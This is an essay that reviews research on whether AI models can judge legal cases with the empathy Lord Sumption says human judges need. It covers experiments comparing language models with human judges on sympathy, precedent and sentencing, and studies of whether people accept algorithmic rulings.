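The difference in the drug-test case was borderline statistically significant. It was clearer, at 42% against 56%, when the analysis excluded one group of New York judges who had read a milder version of the heroin case. The effect also did not appear in every group of judges. Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials treated the dying accountant and the 19-year-old almost identically. In an early version of the strip-search case, Ohio appeal judges were if anything kinder to an armed robber than to a nun, although that difference could easily have been due to chance.

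The visa case is the clearest example of sympathy bending the law. A sick daughter has nothing to do with whether a visa is an identification card. If chance made the two groups of judges alike, the gap of 16 percentage points means that at least about one judge in six would have ruled differently for the other man. The federal judges had a proper way to show mercy, because they also passed sentence, and the law allows a judge to consider motive at that stage. Among those who found forgery, the average sentence was 5.2 months for the father and 7.9 months for the cartel's man. But federal judges were also more likely to find forgery against the cartel's man.

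Rulings like this can affect people who were never in the courtroom. Suppose the father's case comes first and an appeal court, moved by his story, holds that a visa is not an identification card. The cartel's man then benefits from a precedent that a judge would not have made for him. If the cartel case comes first, the father may go to prison under a rule made with the cartel's man in mind.

The strip-search experiment suggests how judges lose sight of those other people. The student's advantage over the robber was 34 percentage points when she sued for herself alone, but only 14 when she sued on behalf of everyone the jail had searched. The evidence for this narrowing was only borderline, but the narrowing makes sense. Suing for everyone seems to have reminded judges of the other prisoners, most of whom were probably more like the robber than the student.

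Some of the other results are easier to defend. A law that allows medical use of marijuana presumably exists for people like the dying accountant, so judges may have been right to read it generously in his case. If so, sympathy helped them see its purpose, and their mistake was to read it less generously for the teenager. The experiment can show that judges treated the two men inconsistently, but not which group read the law correctly. In the bankruptcy case, Wistrich and colleagues accept that a debtor who nurses her mother may seem less likely to have planned to cheat the bank, which is relevant to fraud.

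Lord Devlin, an English judge they quote, thought that when two results are almost equally defensible, a judge who could ignore the merits would be "inhumane". He also admitted that courts sometimes stretch the law, "a little shamefacedly perhaps". The shame makes sense if the judge would not have stretched the law for a less appealing litigant.

These were one-page cases with extreme characters and close legal questions, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary litigation. The judges also lacked some options they would have in court, such as convicting the dying man and suspending his sentence. But real people in a courtroom arouse stronger feelings than characters on a questionnaire, and Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn found a similar effect in a longer and more realistic exercise. Researchers have since given that exercise to AI models.

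Maroney accepts most of these findings but thinks they concern only a small part of emotion. In her view, the experiments tested quick liking and disliking, while judges can also have slow, considered emotions that they examine before acting. Her example is Carlton Reeves, a black federal judge in Mississippi, who sentenced young white men who had set out to attack black people and killed a black man, James Craig Anderson. Reeves's long statement was visibly sad, but he had thought it through, and his sadness was part of how he explained why the crime was so serious. Maroney also cites research in which conservative male judges who had daughters tended to rule differently in cases about gender. She suggests that love for a daughter helps a judge learn what women's lives are like.

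Her distinction matters for Sumption, because the emotion he has in mind is surely closer to Reeves's sadness than to favouring middle-aged accountants. But nobody seems to have shown experimentally that considered emotion leads to better decisions. Maroney relies mainly on examples and on judges' own accounts of their work, and judges are poorly placed to notice when a feeling has misled them. The experiments are good evidence that emotion influences rulings when the law is unclear, but they offer little support for the view that it should.

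### The judge's oath

Every judge in England and Wales swears to do right to all manner of people "without fear or favour, affection or ill will". Sharp took her lecture's title from this oath. The oath seems to exclude the kind of emotional response that Sumption values, and the judges who treated the father more leniently than the cartel's man would have trouble reconciling their rulings with it.

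The usual reply is that a judge can understand a person without favouring them. In *Poetic Justice* (1995), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum compares a good judge to the reader of a novel, who enters into the characters' lives but has no personal stake in what happens to them. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar in Toronto, draws on Nussbaum's work for an ideal of judging in the age of AI. Her ideal combines knowledge of the law with some "inherently human virtues", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026). Such a judge would try to understand the addict and the widow equally well before choosing a sentence.

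This reply works only up to a point. Maroney and a co-author have asked why anyone would want judges to see more perspectives if those perspectives could never guide a decision. If understanding can change the result, some people will gain and others will lose. The oath can allow that when what the judge has understood is legally relevant. The addict's chances of recovery are relevant to his sentence, so a judge who passes a lighter sentence because she understands them has not favoured him. But she would break her oath if she read the definition of fraud more narrowly because she liked him.

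It also matters whether the judge makes the same effort for people she dislikes. Sumption asks for empathy with human "failings and their follies", which suggests he has the less appealing litigants in mind. He is right to emphasize them, because a judge can easily sympathize with a devoted father but is likely to neglect the side of the cartel's man.

### Sumption's own record

As a judge, Sumption distrusted decisions that depended on a general sense of fairness. In the UK Supreme Court's *Patel (Respondent) v Mirza (Appellant)* (2016), Mr Patel had given Mr Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's share price using inside information. The information never came, Mirza never placed the bet, and he kept the money. When Patel sued, Mirza argued that a court should not help someone recover money paid into an illegal scheme.

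In the UK Supreme Court's *Patel v Mirza* (2016), all nine justices agreed that Patel should get his money back, but they disagreed about why. Lord Toulson, joined by four others, wanted courts to weigh the purpose of the law that the claimant had broken, any other public policies at stake, and whether refusing the claim would be proportionate. Sumption preferred a rule that a claimant should generally fail if he has to rely on his own illegal act to make his case. He thought a court could still return the money, because this undoes the illegal bargain instead of enforcing it. He feared that Toulson's approach would turn a legal rule into a matter of discretion, and warned against substituting "a new mess for the old one" (quoted in St John's Chambers, *Illegality a new mess for the old one*, 2018).

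Toulson had good reasons to want to change the older rule, which comes from *Tinsley v Milligan* (1994). In that case, two women put their shared house in one name so that the other could claim welfare benefits dishonestly. The woman who wasn't named still won her share, because she could prove her contribution without mentioning the fraud. If the legal owner had been her daughter, the law would have presumed that the money was a gift, and she might have lost even though the scheme was equally dishonest. Sumption was prepared to accept some arbitrary results to keep the rule predictable. On the same day as *Patel*, he dissented in *Willers v Joyce*, where the majority allowed people to sue over malicious civil claims, partly because it seemed instinctively unjust to leave the victims without compensation.

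In *A Question of Taste*, a lecture at Oxford, Sumption (2017) similarly argued that courts had strayed too far from the words of commercial contracts in search of a sensible result. One of his examples is a contract that lets a shipowner take back a ship if the customer pays the hire late. Owners use this right only when market rates have risen and they can hire the ship out for more. Judges think this looks like bad faith, so they read the clause narrowly. Sumption thought they were rescuing one side from a bad bargain, and that fairness "has nothing to do with commercial contracts".

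He applied this view in hard cases too. In *Arnold v Britton* (2015), he joined the majority in holding holiday chalet owners to leases whose service charge rose by 10% a year. A £90 charge could exceed £550,000 a year by 2072. In the lecture he called the result "grotesque" but defended the decision. Not all of his colleagues saw as sharp a choice between words and common sense. Hodge (2025), who was also in that majority, recalls Bingham's view that English law has always used both the literal meaning of a contract and its purpose.

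This record doesn't have to conflict with the 2026 article. Businesses rely on the words of a contract when they set a price, and they can write a better clause next time. The addict awaiting sentence has no such chance, and the law requires the judge to consider his circumstances. Sumption could consistently want judges to respond to people when they pass sentence or decide where a child should live, but not when they interpret a shipping contract.

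But the article, at least as Irish Legal News reports it, contains no such limit. Sumption writes that a judge's work "can never be impersonal", whereas in 2017 he complained that judges had made the reading of contracts too personal. One sentence in the lecture might reconcile the two: "Instinct and mood play an important role in judicial analysis." Perhaps he means that human judges can't shut out their personal responses even when they ought to. That is probably true, and the experiments support it. But it is a weak reason to stop a machine from interpreting a shipping contract, because a machine that stuck to the words, regardless of who got the worse bargain, would be closer to what Sumption asked of judges in 2017.

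## How do AI models decide cases, and can they respond to people as a judge does?

In experiments since early 2025, researchers have given language models the same case files that human judges received in earlier studies, and most of the models followed the law more closely than the judges did. Sumption's remark that AI is not human intelligence supports his argument only if the difference makes decisions worse.

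### A war crimes appeal

The earliest of these exercises predates the AI models. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn asked American federal judges to decide an appeal based on a real one from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The real defendant, Momčilo Perišić, was the most senior officer in the Yugoslav army and had supported a Serb force that attacked Muslim civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The appeal was about whether prosecutors also had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards those crimes.

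Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant and the precedent. Half the judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. The other half read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Each judge also received one of two real precedents. One supported upholding the conviction because it held that specific direction was not part of the offence, while the other supported reversing it because it held that specific direction was required.

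Two defendants and two precedents make four versions of the case, and each judge decided one. Comparing Horvat with Vuković under the same precedent shows the effect of sympathy, and comparing the two precedents for the same defendant shows the effect of the law. A defendant's later regret has no obvious bearing on what prosecutors must prove about his crime, so a formalist should respond only to the precedent.

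In January 2025 Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Saran repeated the experiment in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) on GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began. They ran each version of the case 25 times, and each time the model had to uphold or reverse the conviction and give a paragraph of reasons. Spamann and Klöhn had also run the experiment on 91 law students. The final version of *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports how far GPT-4o differed from each group of people, and the rates below are calculated from those figures.

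| Defendant | Precedent points towards | Judges who upheld the conviction | Students who upheld it | GPT-4o runs that upheld it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The defendant's character made little difference to GPT-4o. Across both precedents, it upheld Horvat's conviction in 90% of runs and Vuković's in 84%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The judges upheld Horvat's conviction 56% of the time and Vuković's 93% of the time. Spamann and Klöhn originally put the gap at 45%, but Posner and Saran use corrected data. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. None of the judges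 mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons.

With only 31 judges spread over four versions, the 40% in the table probably represents four judges out of ten, and almost all of the gap between the defendants comes from that one group. When the precedent favoured reversal, the judges were about as hard on Horvat as on Vuković. That is odd if they felt sorry for Horvat, because the precedent gave them legal grounds to free him. The two men also differed in nationality, so the experiment cannot show whether judges were rewarding Horvat's regret or being harsher on Vuković because he was a Serb.

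GPT-4o upheld 76% of the convictions when the precedent pointed towards reversal. This qualifies Posner's remark in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that the AI "simply followed the law". The precedents were persuasive, not binding, so GPT-4o could lawfully depart from them, but the students responded to them more strongly. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o leaned towards upholding convictions because most real appeals fail.

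### Can instructions make a model weigh sympathy?

GPT-4o might have disregarded Horvat's remorse because the law made it irrelevant, or because the model could not respond to it. To find out, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take into account how sympathetic the defendant was, since real judges often do. The model's reasons then mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation, but dismissed it. In one answer, it wrote that this work might "evoke some degree of sympathy" but did not cancel his guilt. The model upheld convictions more often than before, and the precedent no longer affected its decisions. Asking it specifically to consider the defendant's regret worked no better.

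They also gave GPT-4o Lon Fuller's 1949 legal fable "The Case of the Speluncean Explorers", in which trapped cavers kill and eat one of their party to survive. Five judges with different philosophies of law disagree about whether the survivors are guilty of murder. The researchers asked how each judge would decide Horvat's appeal under the precedent against him. GPT-4o predicted that two would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. But when the researchers told the model to apply the same philosophies itself, it upheld the conviction every time. When applying legal realism, it used moral and practical arguments to defend the rule instead of departing from it.

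GPT-4o was also poor at predicting real judges' decisions. When Posner and Saran asked how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction, its answer was 17 or 18, about 70%, for every version of the case. The actual rates ranged from 40% to 100%.

The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's decisions only when it was told to play a legal scholar assessing the trial court's decision. Posner and Saran see this as a step towards human judging, but the effect they report is not what Sumption has in mind, because the model agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was Horvat, who had shown remorse, than when it was Vuković.

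They then tested newer models, with mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro followed the precedent, showed no effect of sympathy and, of all the models, differed most from the human judges. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4.1 did so at only one setting of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At a lower temperature, sympathy had no effect and GPT-4.1 tended to do the opposite of what the precedent suggested. It would be hard to call this empathy, since it depended on the temperature setting.

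Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed Horvat's good qualities because it worked from summaries, whereas several newer models could read everything. This doesn't fit their own account of the materials. GPT-4o summarised the roughly 164,000-word trial judgment and the precedent, but it received the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs in full, and those contained the details about the defendant's character.

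Their other explanation is more convincing. Models learn about judging largely from the account that judges and textbooks give of it, which Posner calls the "official story" of law. A judge who spares Horvat out of sympathy writes an opinion about specific direction, so a million such opinions would teach a model plenty of legal reasoning but little about the sympathy. Developers may also have trained models to respect rules. A model might still learn to weigh sympathy if a developer trained it on different material or rewarded different answers.

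### A car crash and a cap on damages

A war crimes appeal is far from a court's ordinary work, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment that Spamann and Daniel Klerman had run on 61 American federal judges using a more everyday case. In that case, Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a crash while her friend Gary is driving. A court values her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law lets her recover the full amount, but Kansas law caps it at $250,000, and the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

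The friends live in one of these states and crash in the other. Some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, where a firm rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The rest had to imagine sitting in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both friends lived at the time. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. Together, these variations produced eight versions of the case.

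The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times on GPT-5, which chose correctly in all 200 runs. Sympathy had no effect on the model and, this time, no clear effect on the judges. The judges applied the cap in 10 of 30 cases with a sympathetic driver, whom it would help, and in 9 of 31 with a sympathetic passenger.

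Many of the judges just made mistakes. In South Dakota, 26 of them chose the wrong state by the experimenters' standard, 14 because they looked at where the friends lived by the time of the trial, after one had moved. Others seem to have disliked the cap. Judges applied it in 31% of cases although the law called for it in 46%, and two judges in Wyoming openly invoked a public policy exception to avoid it. The numbers are too small to be sure, but the pattern looks like a moral response to an injured woman losing two-thirds of her compensation. This differs from sympathy for a likeable person, because a drug dealer with the same injuries would have the same complaint.

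Posner and Saran doubt that all of the judges' "errors" were really errors. Under South Dakota's standard, judges consider where the injury happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. One judge chose Kansas because the friends had rented the car there, the crash happened there and Parker was treated there, which is a defensible reading of a loose standard. The looseness of the standard affects most of the results, because 48 of the 61 judges were given the South Dakota versions. Under Wyoming's clear rule, 10 of 13 judges got the answer right. GPT-5 still did better, but the difference comes from three judges' wrong answers.

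The other models' scores varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50%. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the friends lived, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. Some of the less accurate models also avoided the cap, as the judges had. GPT-4o mentioned it in a third of its wrong rulings, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro applied it whenever the law required.

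All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and people were using much stronger ones by December 2026, so the scores only describe older systems. GPT-5 followed the law more strictly than GPT-4o, but later models may not all have continued in that direction.

### Better judges or worse ones?

A Washington Post column, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, said the first study shows either the fallibility of human judges "or their superior wisdom". As with the forged visa, the argument for fallibility is that what counts as a crime should not depend on how likeable the defendant is. GPT-4o was better at avoiding that mistake, so a defendant whom judges tend to dislike would have good reason to prefer it.

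Posner and Saran lean towards the opposite view. Their main argument is that GPT-4o decided like the law students, and nobody thinks students make better judges than professionals. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in the lecture. The argument seems weak, because people can be worse judges overall and still be better at one part of the job. A student might ignore a defendant's charm but be hopeless at controlling a trial. The students also resembled GPT-4o less in their reasoning than in their votes, since 63% of them discussed how the ruling would affect future behaviour, which the model never did. Professional experience doesn't guarantee care, either. About one judge in ten voted to reverse the conviction after giving reasons for upholding it, although the one-hour time limit may be partly to blame.

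A better argument for the judges is that rules sometimes produce bad results, and someone has to be able to resist them. The Kansas cap is an example. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down because it interfered with the right to have a jury decide damages. The judges who had tried to get round the cap were uncomfortable with a law that turned out to be unconstitutional, though the court's reason was not simply that it was unfair to victims. GPT-5 would have kept applying the cap until a higher court overturned it.

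But judges who resist rules can also defeat good ones. Posner and Saran give the example of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether the accused would fail to return for trial. Many judges also considered the seriousness of the crime. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that a statistical model, which was not a language model, predicted flight better than the judges did. Using it could have cut the number of people in jail by 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges therefore kept some people in jail unnecessarily, though a legal realist might say that they were protecting the public from a badly drafted law.

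None of this establishes Sumption's claim that AI cannot enter into people's failings and follies. Horvat's remorse did not affect how GPT-4o decided, but that is poor evidence for the claim, because even a judge who understood Horvat perfectly should have given his remorse no weight on this point of law. To test whether a model lacks something that a humane judge has, researchers need cases in which the law requires the judge to take the person into account.

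### Sentencing, rewording and bias

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares sentences given by versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers tried giving the models only the case, adding worked examples, and asking for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did.

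The models' consistency has some appeal, since two people who commit the same crime should not get very different sentences because they came before different judges. But the 123 judges have different careers and temperaments, while repeated runs of one model are more like asking one judge the same question many times. Replacing all of a court's judges with a single model would reduce disparity even if the model was too harsh in every case. The researchers used the judges' average sentence as the benchmark for accuracy, while accepting that it may not be correct. An average can be used to measure whether a model is unusually severe, but it is little help in judging whether the model noticed what was different about one offender.

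A more direct test would be to change one relevant fact at a time in the case of the addict who defrauded the widow. Researchers could vary whether he has a place in a treatment programme or has dropped out of three, or whether his children would go into care or stay with their grandmother. They could then check whether the model's sentence changes in the right direction, and by about as much as experienced judges think it should. They could also put the important fact in a long probation report without labelling it as mitigation. A model that found it there would be doing much of what Sumption says only a human can do.

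A fair sentence also shouldn't depend on how somebody phrases the question, yet Jonathan Choi found models highly sensitive to the wording of a prompt. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win in a set of legal disputes. Posner and Saran report that some models changed their answers in up to half of the cases, even when the questions were identical and randomness was set to zero. When Posner and Saran repeated their own 100 runs of GPT-4o from *Judge AI* with the same prompts and settings, 24 came out differently.

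GPT-5 did much better on the car crash. When Posner and Saran reworded its instructions to tell it that it was taking part in an experiment and that the parties' sympathetic qualities were deliberate, it still followed the law every time. One rewording doesn't prove that GPT-5 is stable in general, and it will give stable answers to easy legal questions more often than to hard ones. Human judges might also be inconsistent if they decided the same case twice, but a litigant can't slightly reword a judge's instructions and ask for another decision.

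Models can also be biased in favour of some people. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) looks at the "halo effect", in which one impressive quality makes a person's other qualities seem better. The models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4, showed less of this effect than people do, but more of the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people's character because somebody has wronged them. The results varied between models and between runs, and the models sometimes refused to answer.

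The virtuous victim result suggests that some models absorb human sympathies from their training text, including ones a judge ought to resist, which complicates the view of AI as cold. In a fraud trial, a model with this bias might find the widow more believable simply because she had lost her home, before deciding whether the defendant was to blame. A court could not safely assume that a model which ignored Horvat's charm would also ignore a victim's suffering when it was irrelevant.

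### What would it mean for a model to empathise?

Sumption's "empathy" could mean recognising a tenant's fear or sharing it. A judge can also act on that fear, for instance by explaining a question again more gently. Someone can have one of these abilities without another. A skilled fraudster knows how his victims feel and uses it against them, while a kind but unobservant judge might feel deeply for a witness and misread what is troubling her.

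Models have done well on tests of emotion recognition. In *Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models standard tests that describe a situation and ask what somebody feels or what would help. The models averaged 81% correct, against 56% for people in earlier studies. The six models included ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both now well out of date.

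These tests put the relevant facts in a short passage and offer a list of answers. In court, some relevant facts may go unstated. The ten-year-old who says she wants to live with her father may never mention that she is afraid he will be lonely. A model might infer this from her remark that he eats dinner by himself, but a judge who meets her might also notice how she looks at him when the subject comes up. A model that reads only a transcript would miss that look, as would a human judge reading the same transcript, so the limitation lies more in what the model receives than in what it can understand.

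Whether a model feels anything is much harder to test. A model trained on human writing will sound sympathetic whether or not it feels anything, so its answers are poor evidence either way. Sumption may well be right that today's models feel nothing. But nobody can measure how much a human judge feels either, and a judge hearing her tenth eviction case of the day may feel very little.

Whether a model acts on empathy depends partly on what its makers and users want from it. GPT-4o could predict that a judge guided by natural law would free Horvat, but it upheld his conviction when told to take that approach itself. The same model might console him at length if he wrote to it as a chatbot user. Developers train chatbots to be helpful to the person in the conversation, and that tendency could be dangerous in a judge, who must also be fair to the other side.

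### Do people find AI compassionate?

People often rate AI's compassion highly in conversation. *Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate than Expert Humans* (Ovsyannikova et al., 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 participants read descriptions of somebody's good or bad experience, along with replies written by humans and by a version of GPT-4. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate and generally preferred them. The result held when the human replies came from trained crisis responders, and when participants knew which replies were AI-generated.

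In nine studies reported in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 participants described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply generated by AI. Those who were told that a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, than those who knew it came from AI. Participants also valued a supposedly human reply less if they suspected that AI had helped write it.

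The two findings are compatible. GPT-4 may write more comforting replies than most people do, and those same replies may comfort a reader more if she thinks a person wrote them. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, the label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling or care and less for those that mainly showed understanding, which suggests that people are more willing to believe that a machine understands them than that it cares.

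Neither study shows much about how well a model would judge. A comforting reply to a tenant who is behind with her rent takes nothing from anyone, but a judge who lets her stay makes her landlord wait for money he may need for his own mortgage. The raters were also assessing only a few sentences, where warmth is easy to see and a factual mistake harms no one. A model could easily write a moving paragraph about the widow's suffering and then pass the wrong sentence. A judge's empathy may show in a question to a nervous witness, or in a sentence that gives an addict a chance of treatment, even if the judgment itself sounds dry.

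But the studies do weaken Sumption's argument if he means that a machine cannot find words that people recognise as humane, because models older than today's had already done so. A court could use a model to explain a decision to a litigant in person more kindly and clearly than a hurried judge would, and the judge could still make the decision.

Lord Sumption's argument about the quality of decisions depends on models missing things about people that good judges notice, or giving them the wrong weight, even when the law makes them relevant. That is a reasonable worry about the models in these experiments, which mostly faced questions where sympathy was supposed to be irrelevant. But tests could refute the claim. If models passed a hard version of the sentencing test, with real probation reports and recordings of real hearings, it would be hard to argue that they judge badly because they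 lack empathy.

Sumption could instead argue that nobody should lose a home or a child except by the decision of someone who can feel what that loss is like. He would then have to explain why the feeling matters if the ruling would be the same without it. He might answer that a judge who feels the weight of a decision takes more care over it. That is another claim about results, and a model that handles page 400 as thoroughly as page one could provide that care without feeling anything. Or he might answer that we owe it to the addict to have him sentenced by somebody who could imagine being in his place. This is a moral claim about how people should treat each other, and it would stand even if a machine gave the addict the same 14 months.

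## Do people accept a decision against them less readily from a machine?

Other senior judges share Sumption's prediction that people will accept a defeat less readily from a machine. In February 2026 Lord Reed, President of the Supreme Court, asked a room of students whether they would still trust the legal process if they lost a dispute over a child because AI had decided it. "I suspect you wouldn't," he told them, according to Botsford's *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases*. Reed was right to be tentative, because researchers have good evidence that people think machine judges are less fair, but very little about what people do after a machine has ruled against them.

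### Why losers obey

Courts depend on losers to cooperate. Bailiffs can remove a tenant who refuses to leave, but no official will check every other Friday that a father hands his daughter over to her mother. Most losers do what the court tells them, and psychologists who study procedural justice, meaning how fair people think the process was rather than whether they won, try to explain why.

In the 1970s the American researchers John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued that people care about procedure because it gives them some control over the result. The psychologist Tom Tyler later argued in *Why People Obey the Law* that people obey partly because they think the legal process is fair, not just because they fear punishment. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) draw on decades of such research in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. Litigants who believe that a court treated them fairly are more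 likely to recognise its authority and accept its decision.

People value being heard even when it can't change the decision. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target only after it was final. Those students still thought the procedure was fairer than did students who couldn't comment. The usual explanation is that listening shows respect. A judge who lets the tenant tell her story treats her as someone whose view counts. But she has to believe the judge is listening, so a hearing that looks like a sham may do no good.

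Neutrality and reasons matter because the losing side usually can't tell whether the decision was correct. A tenant who loses, for example, can still notice whether the judge interrupted only her and whether the judgment deals with the cash payment she described. Good reasons reassure her that the judge considered her side without bias. Losers ask for reasons more often than winners do, and they are more likely to accept reasons that are specific.

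Anthony D'Amato, an American legal scholar, suggested in 1977 that the public might find computers more impartial than judges, who can't escape their own prejudices or their privileged place in society. But The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges are "just computing" and cannot reproduce the feeling of having somebody hear your argument. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had already tested a similar claim.

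### The trials of John Smith

In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, race and politics, and gave each of them one story about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In one story John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera because he thinks there is a smudge on the lens. In another the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asks for bail. In the third he has robbed a bank and waved a gun at a teller, who died of a heart attack, and he is waiting to be sentenced. In every story John loses, so he is refused the refund, refused bail or given the maximum sentence of 15 years.

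The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow how the decision-maker had weighed each factor. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and on average rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower. The averages for each story, calculated from the paper's regression results, are as follows.

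| John's case | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for the camera | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.41 |
| Sentence for manslaughter | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.56 |

The differences between the three gaps could easily be due to chance, though the gap looks widest for sentencing, where empathy ought to matter most. The type of case affected the ratings more than the type of judge did. Participants thought it fairer for an algorithm to give John the longest possible sentence than for a human to refuse him a refund. This may be because the refund case went to private arbitration, which people may trust less than a public court.

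In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people and found a gap of 0.58. That is about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings were spread. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who read about a human judge would give the higher rating about 59% of the time, ignoring ties. The gap is real but small enough that many people would not notice it in themselves.

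Giving John a hearing raised the ratings by 0.29 points, and making the decision easy to follow raised them by 0.30. Both changes raised the algorithm's ratings about as much as the human's. The Nation's argument looks too strong, at least as a claim about how outsiders see a hearing, because participants thought it fairer for John to speak to a computer than not to speak at all. The two changes add up to 0.58, the same as the gap between the human and the algorithm, so an algorithm that heard John and decided in a way he could follow was rated about as highly as a human who did neither.

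Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting", but it compares a machine that holds a hearing with a judge who doesn't. English judges normally hear both sides and explain their decisions. When the human in the experiment also held a hearing, the gap was as large as before. Offsetting is more relevant where people currently get very little process. Magistrates convict many people of minor offences, such as watching television without a licence, on written papers alone. Some of those defendants might think it fairer to explain themselves to a machine.

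The researchers also tried to find out why people rated the algorithm lower. They asked participants how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he'd had his say. Doubts about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and doubts about thoroughness for 27%, while doubts about understanding accounted for only 12% and doubts about John's chance to speak for 2%.

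If those figures are right, Sumption's worry about acceptance has less to do with his worry about empathy than he probably thinks. Most of the explained gap comes from a belief that machines are less accurate and less thorough, which better machines could change. But the figures depend on a strong assumption that nobody can check, that nothing else caused both the doubts and the fairness ratings. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may rate it lower on every question, including accuracy. That could easily have happened here, since participants had already read that the algorithm was very accurate.

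### A divorce before an algorithm

Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, asked Americans to imagine that their own marriage had gone cold and that they and their partner had agreed to divorce. Some participants read about a simple divorce with equal shares. Others read about one with technical complications, such as a mortgage and an inheritance, or emotional ones, such as the partner's mental health problems. Either an experienced local judge or a fully automated system would handle the case.

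The first experiment had 608 participants and the second, with much the same design, had 1,214. In the second, people rated their trust in the human judge at 6.6 out of 9 and in the algorithm at 5.7, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Asked how likely they were to submit the case to the court, they averaged 8.3 out of 11 with a human judge and 5.4 with an algorithm, a difference twice as large in standard deviations. They were reluctant to use the algorithm even though they expected it to be faster and cheaper.

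Emotional complications lowered trust in the algorithm, but technical ones did not. This fits the common view that machines can think but not feel, and it gives Sumption and Reed some support. However, the effect was small, and the emotional details did not make people more reluctant to take their case to an algorithm in particular. They were already reluctant in the simple divorce, where the couple agreed about everything and a judge had little to decide.

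### Has the gap shrunk as AI has spread?

Everyone in these experiments answered before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Most had probably never talked with a machine that could follow an argument, and they may have imagined something more like a credit-scoring system than a chatbot. People who now ask a language model about their tenancy might react differently if one judged their case.

The best recent evidence suggests that people still think a machine less fair than a human. It comes from *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), in which 7,651 people judged decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The study also tested a new mixed procedure, in which a human saw the algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision. This removed the fairness gap completely, even when the human scrutinised the recommendation only minimally.

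This finding matters for Sumption's word "seem", which extends his worry to AI-assisted decisions. The participants knew that an algorithm had recommended the decision, but letting a human have the final say was enough to reassure them. Courts may therefore be able to tell losing parties that they used AI, as Sumption wants, without the loss of acceptance he fears. But the public seems bad at judging whether the human did any work. The researchers warn of "human-washing", where a token reviewer makes a bad automated process look respectable.

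The human reviewer closed the gap among white and conservative participants but only narrowed it among black liberals. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of research on public attitudes, reports that in another American study, by Kim and Peng in 2024, people generally preferred human judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. People who expect human judges to treat them badly are presumably less reassured by having one.

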